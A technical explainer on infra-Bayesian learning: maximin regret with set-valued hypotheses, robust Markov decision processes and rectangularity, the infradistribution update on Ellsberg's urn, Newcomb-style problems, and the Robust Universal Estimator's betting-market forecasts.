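Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and two hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, the average reward is at least 0.6 for A and at least 0.3 for B. Under hypothesis 2, A has no guaranteed minimum and B's average reward is at least 0.8. In the real environment, A gives an average reward of 0.6 and B gives 0.9, so both hypotheses are true. The maximin value is 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 0.8 under hypothesis 2. The table gives the results of playing one action for 1,000 rounds.

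| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | 600 | 900 |
| Maximin regret against hypothesis 1 | 600 − 600 = 0 | 600 − 900 = −300 |
| Maximin regret against hypothesis 2 | 800 − 600 = 200 | 800 − 900 = −100 |
| Best-in-hindsight regret | 900 − 600 = 300 | 900 − 900 = 0 |

An agent that believes only hypothesis 1 plays A forever and sees nothing wrong, because it gets exactly what that hypothesis guarantees. Its failure is visible only when we compare what it gets with what hypothesis 2 guarantees.

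Always playing B works here but isn't safe in general. If hypothesis 1 is true and B gives a reward of only 0.3, an agent that always plays B gets a total reward of 300 and has a regret of 300. If hypothesis 2 is true and A gives no reward, an agent that always plays A has a regret of 800. To have low REG against both hypotheses, the agent has to choose its actions based on what it observes.

The last row of the table uses best-in-hindsight regret, the benchmark from adversarial bandits. This regret is never lower than maximin regret against a true hypothesis M. Over the same rounds the agent played, the action with the highest worst-case value under M would have earned at least the maximin value per round on average, because every response stays within M. The best action in hindsight would have earned at least as much. This is why Exp3 already does well against set-valued hypotheses when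 there are only a few arms. Kosoy describes the weaker benchmark as what we accept in return for assuming less about how the environment's responses depend on the arm.

### What low regret secures

Rearranging the definition gives, for every true hypothesis M,

expected total reward ≥ T · max_a f^M(a) − REG(π, M, T).

The agent doesn't need to know which hypotheses are true, because the inequality holds for all of them at once. Suppose an algorithm keeps its regret over 1,000 rounds to 50 against both hypotheses in the example. Its total is then at least 550 by hypothesis 1 and at least 750 by hypothesis 2, so the agent is guaranteed at least 750. Adding a pessimistic hypothesis to the class therefore doesn't lower the guarantee to that hypothesis's level, although a larger class may be harder to learn.

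This partly answers the charge of excessive caution. Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a certain $45 and a $100 bet on red. If its only hypothesis is that the chance of red is always between 0.4 and 0.9, it takes the $45 every time. Now add the hypothesis that the chance is never below 0.8. If that is true, an agent with low regret must earn close to $80 per round in the long run, so it can't keep taking the $45. It has to try the bet often enough to learn whether the new hypothesis holds. It is cautious only about what its true hypotheses leave uncertain.

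The answer depends on whether the agent faces the urn more than once. If it faces the urn only once, it can't learn which hypothesis holds, and the objection to taking the $45 is as strong as before.

Even over many rounds, an agent with low maximin regret can miss reward it could have earned. In the example with two actions, an agent that earns 800 has no regret against either hypothesis, though always playing B would have earned 900. The missing 100 doesn't count as regret because neither hypothesis guaranteed it. Many learning algorithms will earn some of this extra reward anyway, but showing that they do requires a separate proof.

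The agent may also fail to learn to cooperate with Tit for Tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a hypothesis's sets don't depend on the history, they must allow the opponent to defect in any round, because Tit for Tat defects after some histories. The worst-case value is then 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent that always defects therefore has no maximin regret, although always cooperating would have earned it far more. Maximin regret can include this loss only if the hypotheses can describe how the agent's last move affects the opponent's next one.

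If no hypothesis in the class is true, the definition promises nothing, because its maximum covers only consistent environments.

### Should hypotheses have prior probabilities?

The definition of REG deals with one hypothesis at a time, and there is some disagreement about how to combine the results. The simplest method is to ask for a single bound that covers every hypothesis in the class. This usually fails if the class contains hypotheses of unlimited complexity, because complex hypotheses take longer to learn. The alternative is to give each hypothesis a prior weight w(M) and bound the weighted average

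Σ w(M) · REG(π, M, T).

In the comments on an online introduction to credal sets, one reader found it strange to assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses but assume the worst case within each one. Kosoy was also asked what could justify such probabilities if the exact truth is outside the class. The overlap between set-valued hypotheses makes this question harder to answer. In the example with two actions, both hypotheses are true, so weights that sum to one can't be the probabilities that each is true.

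Kosoy replied that the weights can come from a prior over complete descriptions of the world, most of them too complex to use. The designer replaces each description with a weaker set-valued hypothesis that the agent can handle, and gives that hypothesis the description's probability. Several of these hypotheses can then be true at once without conflict.

Kosoy also suggested using the weights to tolerate more regret for complex hypotheses. Since REG is never negative, a weighted average of 20 limits the regret against a hypothesis of weight 0.1 to 200. For a weight of 0.01 the limit is 2,000, but over 1,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1,000 in any case. On this view the weights need no justification as beliefs, but the guarantee for a hypothesis with a tiny weight becomes useful only after a very long time.

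Pathak had expected the definition to use credal sets differently. He proposed keeping ordinary environments as the hypotheses, with ordinary regret for each, and using a credal set to express uncertainty about which environment is real. The agent would minimise its average regret under the worst distribution in that set. If the set contains every distribution over the environments, this is the usual worst-case regret, and if it contains only one, it is Bayesian regret.

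Kosoy objected that the proposal doesn't address non-realisability at all, and Pathak agreed that he had lost sight of the original goal. The example of the copied bits shows the problem. A complete environment specifies every first bit, so an agent that knew the environment would score 2 points per round. If the class includes every sequence of first bits, every agent falls short of that benchmark by at least half a point per round on some sequence. If the class leaves out the real sequence, the agent has no guarantee. Under the set-valued copying rule, the benchmark is only 1 point per round, which an agent can earn whatever the first bits are.

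Another reader suggested combining the two ideas by replacing the prior with a credal set over set-valued hypotheses. Kosoy had already mentioned this option in the thread, noting that it includes both the weighted average and the single worst-case bound as special cases. According to a comment there, Kosoy's papers focus entirely on worst-case bounds, which need no prior.

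## How do constraints work when actions have lasting effects?

A hypothesis has to let the permitted set depend on the agent's situation in order to describe an opponent that retaliates or a mistake that ruins every later round. The agent then needs a plan for a whole history. This can create a new problem for worst-case planning, because an agent that updates carelessly on what it sees may abandon a good plan halfway through.

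### Robust Markov decision processes

For each state s and action a, a robust Markov decision process has a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state and reward, where an ordinary one has a single distribution. The agent tries to make the expected sum of its discounted rewards large, multiplying a reward t rounds away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Researchers have studied these processes actively since the mid-2000s, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

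Even a single remembered move can change what the agent should do. Consider the repeated prisoner's dilemma again (3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), and let the state be the agent's own last move. Suppose the opponent always defects after the agent defects, and cooperates with probability at least 0.9 after the agent cooperates. Always cooperating then averages at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points per round, while alternating between the two moves guarantees 2.3 and always defecting guarantees about 1. A patient agent that plans for the worst case therefore cooperates, but it would defect if its sets ignored the history.

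The set T(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, but the distribution the environment picks from it may depend on the entire history. A selection, which *Crisp supra decision processes* calls a copolicy, is a rule that picks one permitted distribution after every history and action. Each selection is a complete environment, and the hypothesis is true if the real environment is one of them.

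The same post gives the example of a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct. Each year, conservationists either manage the population, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of extinction, or do nothing. If they do nothing, the chance is 20 per cent when connectivity between the core groups of tigers is 25 per cent, and 8 per cent when connectivity is 50 per cent. Connectivity is hard to estimate and changes over time, so the hypothesis permits any chance from 8 to 20 per cent.

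This interval comes from leaving connectivity out of the state, and a designer can use the same method on much larger models. The designer merges many detailed states into one, which permits every distribution that any of the original states would give, along with mixtures of those distributions. If the detailed process is the true one, the coarse hypothesis is also true, and its guarantees hold in the full process.

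### Planning backwards

Let V(s) be the most that the agent can guarantee itself from state s onwards. It satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of min over P ∈ T(s, a) of E_P[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The agent picks an action, and the adversary then picks the distribution that makes the reward plus the discounted future value lowest.

Suppose a year with tigers is worth 1, managing them costs 0.2 and γ is 0.9. With one year left, managing has no later benefit, so the conservationists do nothing and get 1. With two years left, doing nothing guarantees 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.72, while managing guarantees 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.94 × 1, or about 1.65. With three years left, managing is better because it guarantees about 2.26, while doing nothing guarantees about 2.24.

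Each step backwards shrinks the effect of the starting guess by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge to the unique solution for an unlimited future. Here the solution is to manage every year, which is worth about 5.19. Doing nothing every year is worth between 3.57 and 5.81, depending on the extinction rate.

*Crisp supra decision processes* reports that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The adversary gains nothing from a long memory either. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that when backward planning works, an adversary that changes its distributions over time can do no more damage than one that fixes them forever. The agent's guarantee therefore covers environments with very complicated histories without becoming weaker.

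### When backward planning is valid

The Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is correct if the environment's behavior at one state and action doesn't restrict its behavior at others. Researchers call this condition rectangularity because the permitted environments form a Cartesian product, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. The founding results for robust decision processes appeared in 2005, in separate papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had stated a corresponding condition for sets of beliefs in 2003.

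Suppose a storm has closed exactly one of two bridges on a route, and a closed bridge adds an hour's detour. The total delay is one hour whichever bridge is closed. But if the state records only the traveller's position, and not whether the first bridge was closed, backward planning treats either bridge as possibly closed on arrival and counts an hour for each, or two hours in total. The traveller would then choose a different route with a certain delay of an hour and a half.

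The mistake is adding up worst cases that can't occur together. The designer can correct it by recording in the state whether the first bridge was open. If it was, the second is certainly closed. With this record, choices at different states no longer restrict each other.

Such repairs are not always practical. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. The best policy may also have to depend on the history. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with backward planning for all rewards. Some other sets work if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but each can be replaced by a rectangular set that gives every policy the same value as the original set.

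Rectangularity has a stronger and a weaker version, which differ in what the adversary can respond to. The stronger version, used above, makes the sets independent across actions as well as states. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with a firm that orders stock. Under the stronger version, the adversary could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. A more natural assumption is that demand can depend on the stock in hand but not on the latest order, which the weaker version allows.

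The agent may be guaranteed nothing if an adversary sees its action before choosing how the environment responds. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability p and another leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent reaches a bad state. An adversary that chooses p after seeing the action can send the agent to the bad state every time. If the adversary has to choose p first, an agent that picks between the two actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. A designer can model this weaker adversary by treating each way of randomising as a separate action, as Kosoy does for bandits.

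Neither version can express that p is unknown but constant, since both allow p to differ from visit to visit. Expressing this takes a separate hypothesis for each value of p, as with the traffic constants.

### The three-colour urn

Rectangularity also matters when an agent learns something before it makes a final choice. Ellsberg's 1961 paper describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent can bet that it is black or yellow, or that it is red or yellow. Either bet pays 1 if it wins. The bet on black or yellow is worth exactly 2/3, because 60 of the 90 balls win. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore bets on black or yellow.

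Now someone tells the agent that the ball isn't yellow and lets it switch bets. Suppose the agent conditions every distribution in its set separately. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of black becomes b/(30 + b), which can be as low as 0. The chance of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which is never below 1/3. In the worst case, the bet on black or yellow is now worth 0 and the other bet is worth 1/3, so the agent switches.

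An agent that always switches after "not yellow" wins on red and on yellow, which is the bet it rejected at the start. It would even pay a small fee to get that bet. Theorists call this failure dynamic inconsistency.

The agent's set is not rectangular, because the number b determines both the chance of hearing "not yellow", (30 + b)/90, and the chance of red afterwards, 30/(30 + b). Their product is always 1/3, since 30 of the 90 balls are red.

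One repair is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. Each of the two chances ranges from 1/3 to 1, so if they vary independently, the overall chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The bet on black or yellow is then worth 0 from the start, and the agent prefers red or yellow both before and after the news. The agent is now consistent, but only because it has given up the one thing it knew for certain about the urn, that the chance of red is 1/3.

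### Infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel's solution leaves the set as it is and changes the update. An infradistribution is a set of pairs (m, c). The measure m gives every outcome a weight of at least zero, like a probability distribution, but the weights need not sum to one. The constant c is a fixed amount of reward. If f is the reward for each outcome, the value of f is the lowest that any pair gives it:

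Ψ(f) = min over (m, c) ∈ Ψ of [m(f) + c],

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. A credal set is the special case in which the weights in every m sum to one and every c is zero.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update in the form that they put into a program. Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the reward it would have received on the outcomes that L rules out. Each pair then changes as follows:

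(m, c) → (m restricted to L, c + m(g outside L)).

The agent removes the measure's weight outside L and adds the expected reward from outside L to the constant. It then rescales the whole set so that a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1.

The rescaling uses the same numbers for every pair, so a pair that gave L a low probability keeps a small measure. adamShimi points out that conditioning each distribution separately loses this information too. If the set contains only one pair, the rescaling removes the constant and the result is Bayes' rule.

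In the urn, "not yellow" leaves a weight of 30/90 on red and b/90 on black. Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so the constant becomes (60 − b)/90. The bet on black or yellow is then worth b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3 for every b. The bet on red or yellow is worth 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is lowest, at 1/3, when all 60 non-red balls are black. These values already satisfy the scaling condition, so rescaling does not change them.

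| | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", conditioning each distribution separately | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with the infradistribution update | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An infradistribution can also take the form of a single function from rewards to values. Each pair's value is a linear function of f plus a constant, and the minimum of such functions is concave. This means that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the same mixture of their values. The function also never falls when a reward rises. adamShimi describes a theorem that makes the two forms equivalent, given some further technical conditions. For the urn, the function is

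Ψ(f) = ⅓ f(red) + ⅔ min(f(black), f(yellow)),

because the worst case gives all 60 unknown balls whichever colour pays less. Updating on "not yellow" fixes f(yellow) at the reward y that the agent had at stake there. After rescaling, the function is

Ψ′(f) = [f(red) + 2 min(f(black), y)] / (1 + 2y).

The reversal can't return because rescaling subtracts the same number from every value and then divides by the same positive number, which keeps the options in the order they had before the news.

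It also shows why credal sets are not enough. If y is ½, a bet that pays 1 on black is worth ½, and so is a bet that pays only ½ on black. Under a credal set, halving every reward halves the value, so no credal set could value both bets at ½.

Under this update, after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent prefers black to red if both bets would have paid on yellow, and red to black if neither would have. Many people will find this odd because the remaining choice is the same in both cases. A critic can fairly ask why the payoff on yellow should affect that choice once yellow has been ruled out.

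The defence is that bets on black and yellow hedge each other, because the number of red balls is known and the other 60 are all black or yellow. An agent that wins on both colours is protected against any split of those 60, and would lose that protection by switching. Someone who rejects this reasoning has to accept another drawback, such as the reversal or the enlarged set that no longer fixes the number of red balls.

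The reward at stake elsewhere can depend on the agent's plans. In an example from Diffractor, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

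If the coin lands heads, conditioning separately makes the two answers look equally good, since either might earn 0. The table shows the guaranteed value of each answer, evaluated before the toss.

| What the agent would have said after tails | Says "heads" now | Says "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

The best answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails. The update lets the agent follow the best plan while making decisions as they arise, but as adamShimi notes, the agent must still work out the reward on branches that never happened.

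### Learning when mistakes can be permanent

An agent with several hypotheses needs time to find out which ones hold, so theorists study how well it does as the discount factor γ tends to 1 and the distant future counts for more. They multiply the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, so that earning 1 in every round gives a total of 1. A policy's regret against a hypothesis M is the highest total that any policy can guarantee under M, minus the total that this policy guarantees under M.

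A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to 0 against every hypothesis in the class. Regret is measured against a best policy, so a best policy must exist. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves that the permitted distributions over histories change continuously with the policy, which is an important step in showing that a best policy exists.

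Temporary mistakes don't prevent learning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent spends its first 50 rounds on experiments, it loses at most 1 − γ^50. This bound is about 0.39 when γ is 0.99, 0.05 when it is 0.999 and 0.005 when it is 0.9999.

Permanent mistakes do prevent it. Suppose the conservationists have two hypotheses about the tigers. Under one, the population survives if they manage it and dies out within a year if they don't. Under the other, the disturbance from managing them kills the tigers, and doing nothing is safe. If the conservationists manage with probability q in the first year, they lose the tigers with probability 1 − q under one hypothesis and q under the other. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. If each year with tigers is worth 1, whether or not the conservationists manage them, the regret against that hypothesis is at least γ/2, so it can't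 tend to 0.

An action is a trap if the agent can never get back to a good state after taking it. Arora and colleagues constructed one, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces traps together with learnability. A theorem about learning has to exclude traps in some way, for example by assuming that the environment resets after every episode or that the agent can always recover.

Permanent damage within a single hypothesis is not a problem for the theory. Extinction was also permanent in the original tiger example, and the calculation of the guaranteed value, 5.19, already included it. The difficulty arises when different actions are fatal under different hypotheses.

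This restriction is severe because many real mistakes are permanent. If a class contains traps, an agent can still give each hypothesis a prior weight and maximise the weighted average of the guaranteed totals. It then takes whichever gamble looks best under its prior, but has no assurance that its regret will be low.

The same method does learn a countable, learnable class if every weight is positive. The agent's average regret is at most that of the policies that learn the class, and theirs tends to 0. Regret is never negative, so the agent's regret against each hypothesis also tends to 0.

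### Environments that predict the agent

Some environments respond to the agent's policy before the agent acts. A plain credal set is sometimes enough to handle them. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. The agent can refuse to bet, or it can bet on its answer, gaining $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

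The correct answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian agent that thinks Omega chooses the question independently of the agent's answers will bet. But it would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can pick one it gets wrong. It loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set permits every way of choosing the question refuses the bet and loses nothing.

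Refusing does not help in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. If the predictor is never wrong, agents that take only the opaque box get $1 million, and agents that take both get $1,000.

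According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell and others showed in 2021 that agents that learn the values of actions can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it is still the best one in an environment set up for an agent that follows it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because once the box is full, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more.

A set-valued hypothesis can contain one environment for each prediction, but this alone also gives the wrong answer. If the opaque box may be full or empty whatever the agent does, taking only that box guarantees nothing, while taking both boxes guarantees $1,000. Diffractor's "Nirvana trick" adds a rule that the agent gets the best possible reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

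| Agent takes | Prediction is one box | Prediction is both boxes | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Best possible reward | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Best possible reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The adversary chooses the environment after seeing the agent's policy, and it avoids any environment that would give the agent the best possible reward. The minimum reward therefore always comes from a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. The agent never receives the best possible reward, which only removes wrong predictions from the calculation. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent they programmed also finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

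Evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the expected reward given that the agent chooses it, also recommends taking one box. But it differs from this approach in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An evidential agent that has seen heads refuses, because paying would now only cost it $100.

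Suppose the best possible reward is $10,000, and the infra-Bayesian agent counts itself as receiving it whenever it contradicts the prediction. If the prediction is right, a policy of paying earns ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 on average. If the prediction is wrong, the policy earns ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000 on average, because the agent contradicts the prediction after heads and gets nothing after tails. Paying therefore guarantees an average of at least $4,950, while refusing guarantees only $0.

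Seeing heads doesn't change the comparison. The update adds $5,000 to the constant for the environment that predicts payment and nothing to the constant for the other, so the agent still pays. People disagree about whether paying is rational at that point, but the agent would have chosen to pay before the toss.

Diffractor describes two versions of the trick. In one, a contradiction brings infinite reward. This version can represent any problem in which the environment depends on the policy, but it fails if the agent randomises, because a random choice contradicts every definite prediction with positive probability and so has infinite expected reward. In the other, a contradiction brings the highest ordinary reward in every later round. This version is mathematically simpler but covers fewer problems.

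*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* removes the invented reward. The agent tries to minimise a loss between 0 and 1, and the probabilities in a permitted set may sum to less than one. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction. If the agent's action doesn't match the prediction stored in the state, the process stops and all its remaining probability disappears. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, just like the best possible outcome, so the adversary avoids it.

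The sets are "fuzzy" because a distribution can partially belong to a set. If a set contains 0.3 times a distribution but no larger multiple of it, the distribution belongs to the set to degree 0.3. Diffractor later wrote that the trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now follows naturally from the mathematics.

The fuzzy version still fails on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. An agent that would do so gets $1 million. But the hypothesis also permits an environment where the predictor makes the opposite prediction and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so it never contradicts the prediction and no probability disappears. The worst case under every policy is therefore an empty box, so the most the agent can guarantee is $1,000,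 by taking both boxes.

The post calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if some optimal policy stays optimal after any change that affects only situations that never arise under the changed policy. When the condition holds, policies that are optimal for the fuzzy process become optimal for the original problem as γ tends to 1.

If the problem repeats, a slightly unreliable predictor is enough to meet the condition. Suppose the predictor still fills the second box 1 per cent of the time when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full then has a 1 per cent chance per episode of contradicting that prediction. If the environment repeats the wrong prediction for n episodes, it keeps only 0.99^n of its probability, which is about 37 per cent after 100 episodes and less than 1 per cent after 500.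 Over enough episodes, the agent's best policy is again to take only the second box when it is full.

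## How does the agent find out which constraints hold?

An agent with many set-valued hypotheses needs a rule for shifting its trust among them as it observes outcomes. Bayes' rule can't do this by itself, because a set of distributions doesn't assign the data a single probability. The Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), which Appel and Kosoy published in 2025, uses an imaginary betting market instead. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's prices are the agent's forecast. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to make money whenever the forecast violates the hypothesis's constraint. No bettor can make money forever, so the forecasts must come to satisfy the constraints of every true hypothesis.

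### Why Bayes' rule does not apply directly

Suppose ten rounds of copied bits all come out as 00. Under the copying rule, this record can have any probability from 0 to 1, depending on which permitted environment produced it.

Picking one number from this range doesn't help. If the agent uses the highest permitted probability, the hypothesis that permits everything scores 1 on every possible record, so no run of matches can favour the copying rule over it. If the agent uses the lowest, both hypotheses score 0 on every record. Averaging over the set turns the copying rule into an ordinary hypothesis that forecasts the first bits. An unlucky run of first bits can then lead the agent to reject it, as happened with the Bayesian agent.

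### What the data can settle

Data can still refute a constraint. One mismatch refutes the rule that the bits always match. The weaker rule that they match with probability at least 0.99 allows some mismatches, but ten mismatches in 20 rounds would have a probability below one in a hundred trillion in any environment that obeys the rule. After such a result, an agent can reject the weaker rule with great confidence, although never with certainty.

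Data can't confirm that a constraint is the tightest one that holds. If the first million pairs are all 00, they fit both the copying rule and the tighter rule "every pair is 00". An environment bound only by the copying rule may output 11 in the next round, or never. Kosoy and Pathak make the same point about hypotheses that consist of linear equations. If the adversary always happens to satisfy an extra equation, the learner can't tell whether that equation is a real constraint. They add that the learner doesn't need to know, because it loses nothing by being unaware of freedom that the adversary never uses.

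The theory of random sequences suggests that this difficulty is fundamental. Suppose a forecaster gives only an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1, such as 0.4 to 0.6. A gambler can then bet on a 1 at a price of 0.6 or against it at a price of 0.4. A sequence is random for that interval if no computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount without borrowing. A sequence that is random for one interval is also random for any interval that contains it. But *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) shows that a sequence may have no narrowest interval, and that where there is one, it may still have a positive width.

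According to *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022), for every probability interval of positive width, some law with an exact probability in each round has the same random sequences as the interval. That law changes over time, and no program can compute it. A learner limited to computable tests therefore loses little by assuming only that each round's probability lies within the interval.

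### A distance that runs one way

To improve its forecasts, the agent needs a measure of how badly a forecast breaks a constraint. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, whose square for two distributions μ and ν is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)ν(o)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. The distance from a forecast μ to a credal set Φ is the distance to the nearest member:

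D(μ → Φ) = min over ν ∈ Φ of D(μ, ν).

For the copying rule, the nearest member has the forecast's probabilities for 00 and 11, scaled up to sum to one. If the forecast gives a match probability q, the squared distance is 1 − √q, whatever the forecast for the first bit. This is about 0.29 when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 1.

The measure has to be one-sided, running from the forecast to the set. A forecast inside the set breaks no constraint, because the environment is allowed to behave in exactly that way. If the measure ran from the set to the forecast, it would depend on the member farthest from the forecast. Under the copying rule, the best forecast would then give 00 and 11 a probability of one half each. But the environment that always outputs 00 is also in the set, and its squared distance from this forecast is 0.29. Even a forecaster who knew the rule perfectly would therefore be assigned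 a squared distance of at least 0.29 in every round.

One-sidedness also lets the agent satisfy several hypotheses at once. The environment's real distribution lies in the set of every true hypothesis, so there is always some forecast at distance zero from all of them. (If the belief is itself a set Ψ, Appel and Kosoy take the largest distance from any member of Ψ to Φ, which is small when Ψ is almost a subset of Φ.)

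### Bayes' rule as a market

For ordinary hypotheses, Bayes' rule already works like a betting market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) considers bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If a bettor gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the price is 0.5, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the event happens and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule would multiply the bettor's weight by the same factors.

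A bettor for a set-valued hypothesis has no single probability to bet on, so in RUE it uses the permitted distribution nearest to the current prices. The bettor for the copying rule therefore keeps the market's probability for the first bit and bets only against mismatches.

### The Robust Universal Estimator

The bettors, their wealth and the prices are all quantities in a calculation that the agent carries out. Each round has four steps.

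1. For every action a, the market sets its forecast M̂(a) to the distribution μ that minimises the sum, over all bettors B, of (wealth of B) × 2D²(μ → M_B(a)), where M_B is the bettor's hypothesis. Rich bettors therefore pull the forecast harder.
2. The agent takes an action and sees an outcome o.
3. For the action taken, each bettor finds μ_B, the distribution in its set nearest to the forecast M̂.
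4. The market multiplies the bettor's wealth by √(μ_B(o)/M̂(o)) + D²(M̂ → M_B).

The formula in the last step is easier to understand as a bet. The bettor holds back a share D² of its wealth and stakes a share √(μ_B(o)M̂(o)) on each outcome o. The stakes sum to 1 − D², so the stakes and the reserve together equal the bettor's wealth. A stake on o pays out at the market's odds, so it is divided by M̂(o), which gives the square root in the formula.

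The prices in step 1 keep the total wealth the same whichever outcome occurs. At the minimum, moving a little probability towards an outcome o leaves the weighted sum of distances unchanged, to a first approximation. Appel and Kosoy calculate that this move changes each bettor's own term at a rate equal to minus the profit per unit of wealth that the bettor would make if o occurred. So for every o, all the bettors' gains and losses cancel.

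The calculation needs one extra bettor to avoid dividing by zero. This bettor always bets on the uniform distribution, and its starting wealth can be tiny. If an outcome's price were zero, raising it slightly would bring the forecast closer to the uniform distribution by more than it could move the forecast away from the other sets, so a forecast with a zero price can never be the minimum.

### Two rounds of copied bits

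Suppose there are two bettors with half of the wealth each. The hypothesis of the "copied" bettor is that the second bit always equals the first, and that of the "reversed" bettor is that it always differs. The auxiliary bettors are left out. If the forecast gives a match probability q, the weighted sum of distances is smallest at

q = c²/(c² + v²),

where c is the wealth of the copied bettor and v that of the reversed bettor. With equal wealth, q is 0.5.

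Now the bits match. The copied bettor kept a reserve of 1 − √0.5 = 0.293 and staked 0.707 on a match at a price of 0.5. The stake pays 1.414, so the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.293 + 1.414 = 1.707. The reversed bettor staked 0.707 on a mismatch and keeps only its reserve, so its wealth is multiplied by 0.293. The two bettors now have 0.854 and 0.146, which still adds up to 1.

In the second round, q is therefore 0.854²/(0.854² + 0.146²), or about 0.971. Another match multiplies the copied bettor's wealth by 1.029 and the reversed bettor's by 0.831.

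| | At the start | After one match | After two matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of "copied" | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.878 |
| Wealth of "reversed" | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Forecast probability of a match | 0.500 | 0.971 | 0.981 |

The first bits don't appear in this calculation. Whether the pair is 00 or 11, the copied bettor's nearest distribution gives it 1/q times the market's probability, so the payout is the same. After any match the bettor's factor is 1/√q + 1 − √q, which is never below 1, so an opponent who controls the first bits can't take any of the bettor's wealth.

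If a single mismatch occurred in the third round, the copied bettor would keep less than 1 per cent of its wealth, and the reversed bettor would hold nearly all the wealth.

RUE reduces the weight of a refuted hypothesis more slowly than Bayes' rule does. Bayes' rule would have cut the reversed bettor's weight to zero after the first match, while RUE leaves it with 12 per cent of the wealth after two. The forecast depends on the squares of the bettors' wealth, so the forecast probability of a mismatch falls faster than the reversed bettor's share of the wealth. After 100 matches, that probability is below 1 in 10,000, and the squared distances add up to less than 0.4 over an unlimited run.

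### Why the errors must stop

The general guarantee relies on two facts about the bettor for a true hypothesis M. The bettor can never own more than the total wealth, which is 1, and its wealth tends to grow whenever the forecast is outside M's set.

For the growth, suppose the environment draws the outcome from a distribution θ in M's set. Let F be the factor by which the bettor's wealth changes, and D² the squared distance from the forecast to the set. Then

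E[1/F] ≤ E_θ[√(M̂(o)/μ_B(o))] ≤ Σ √(M̂(o)μ_B(o)) = 1 − D².

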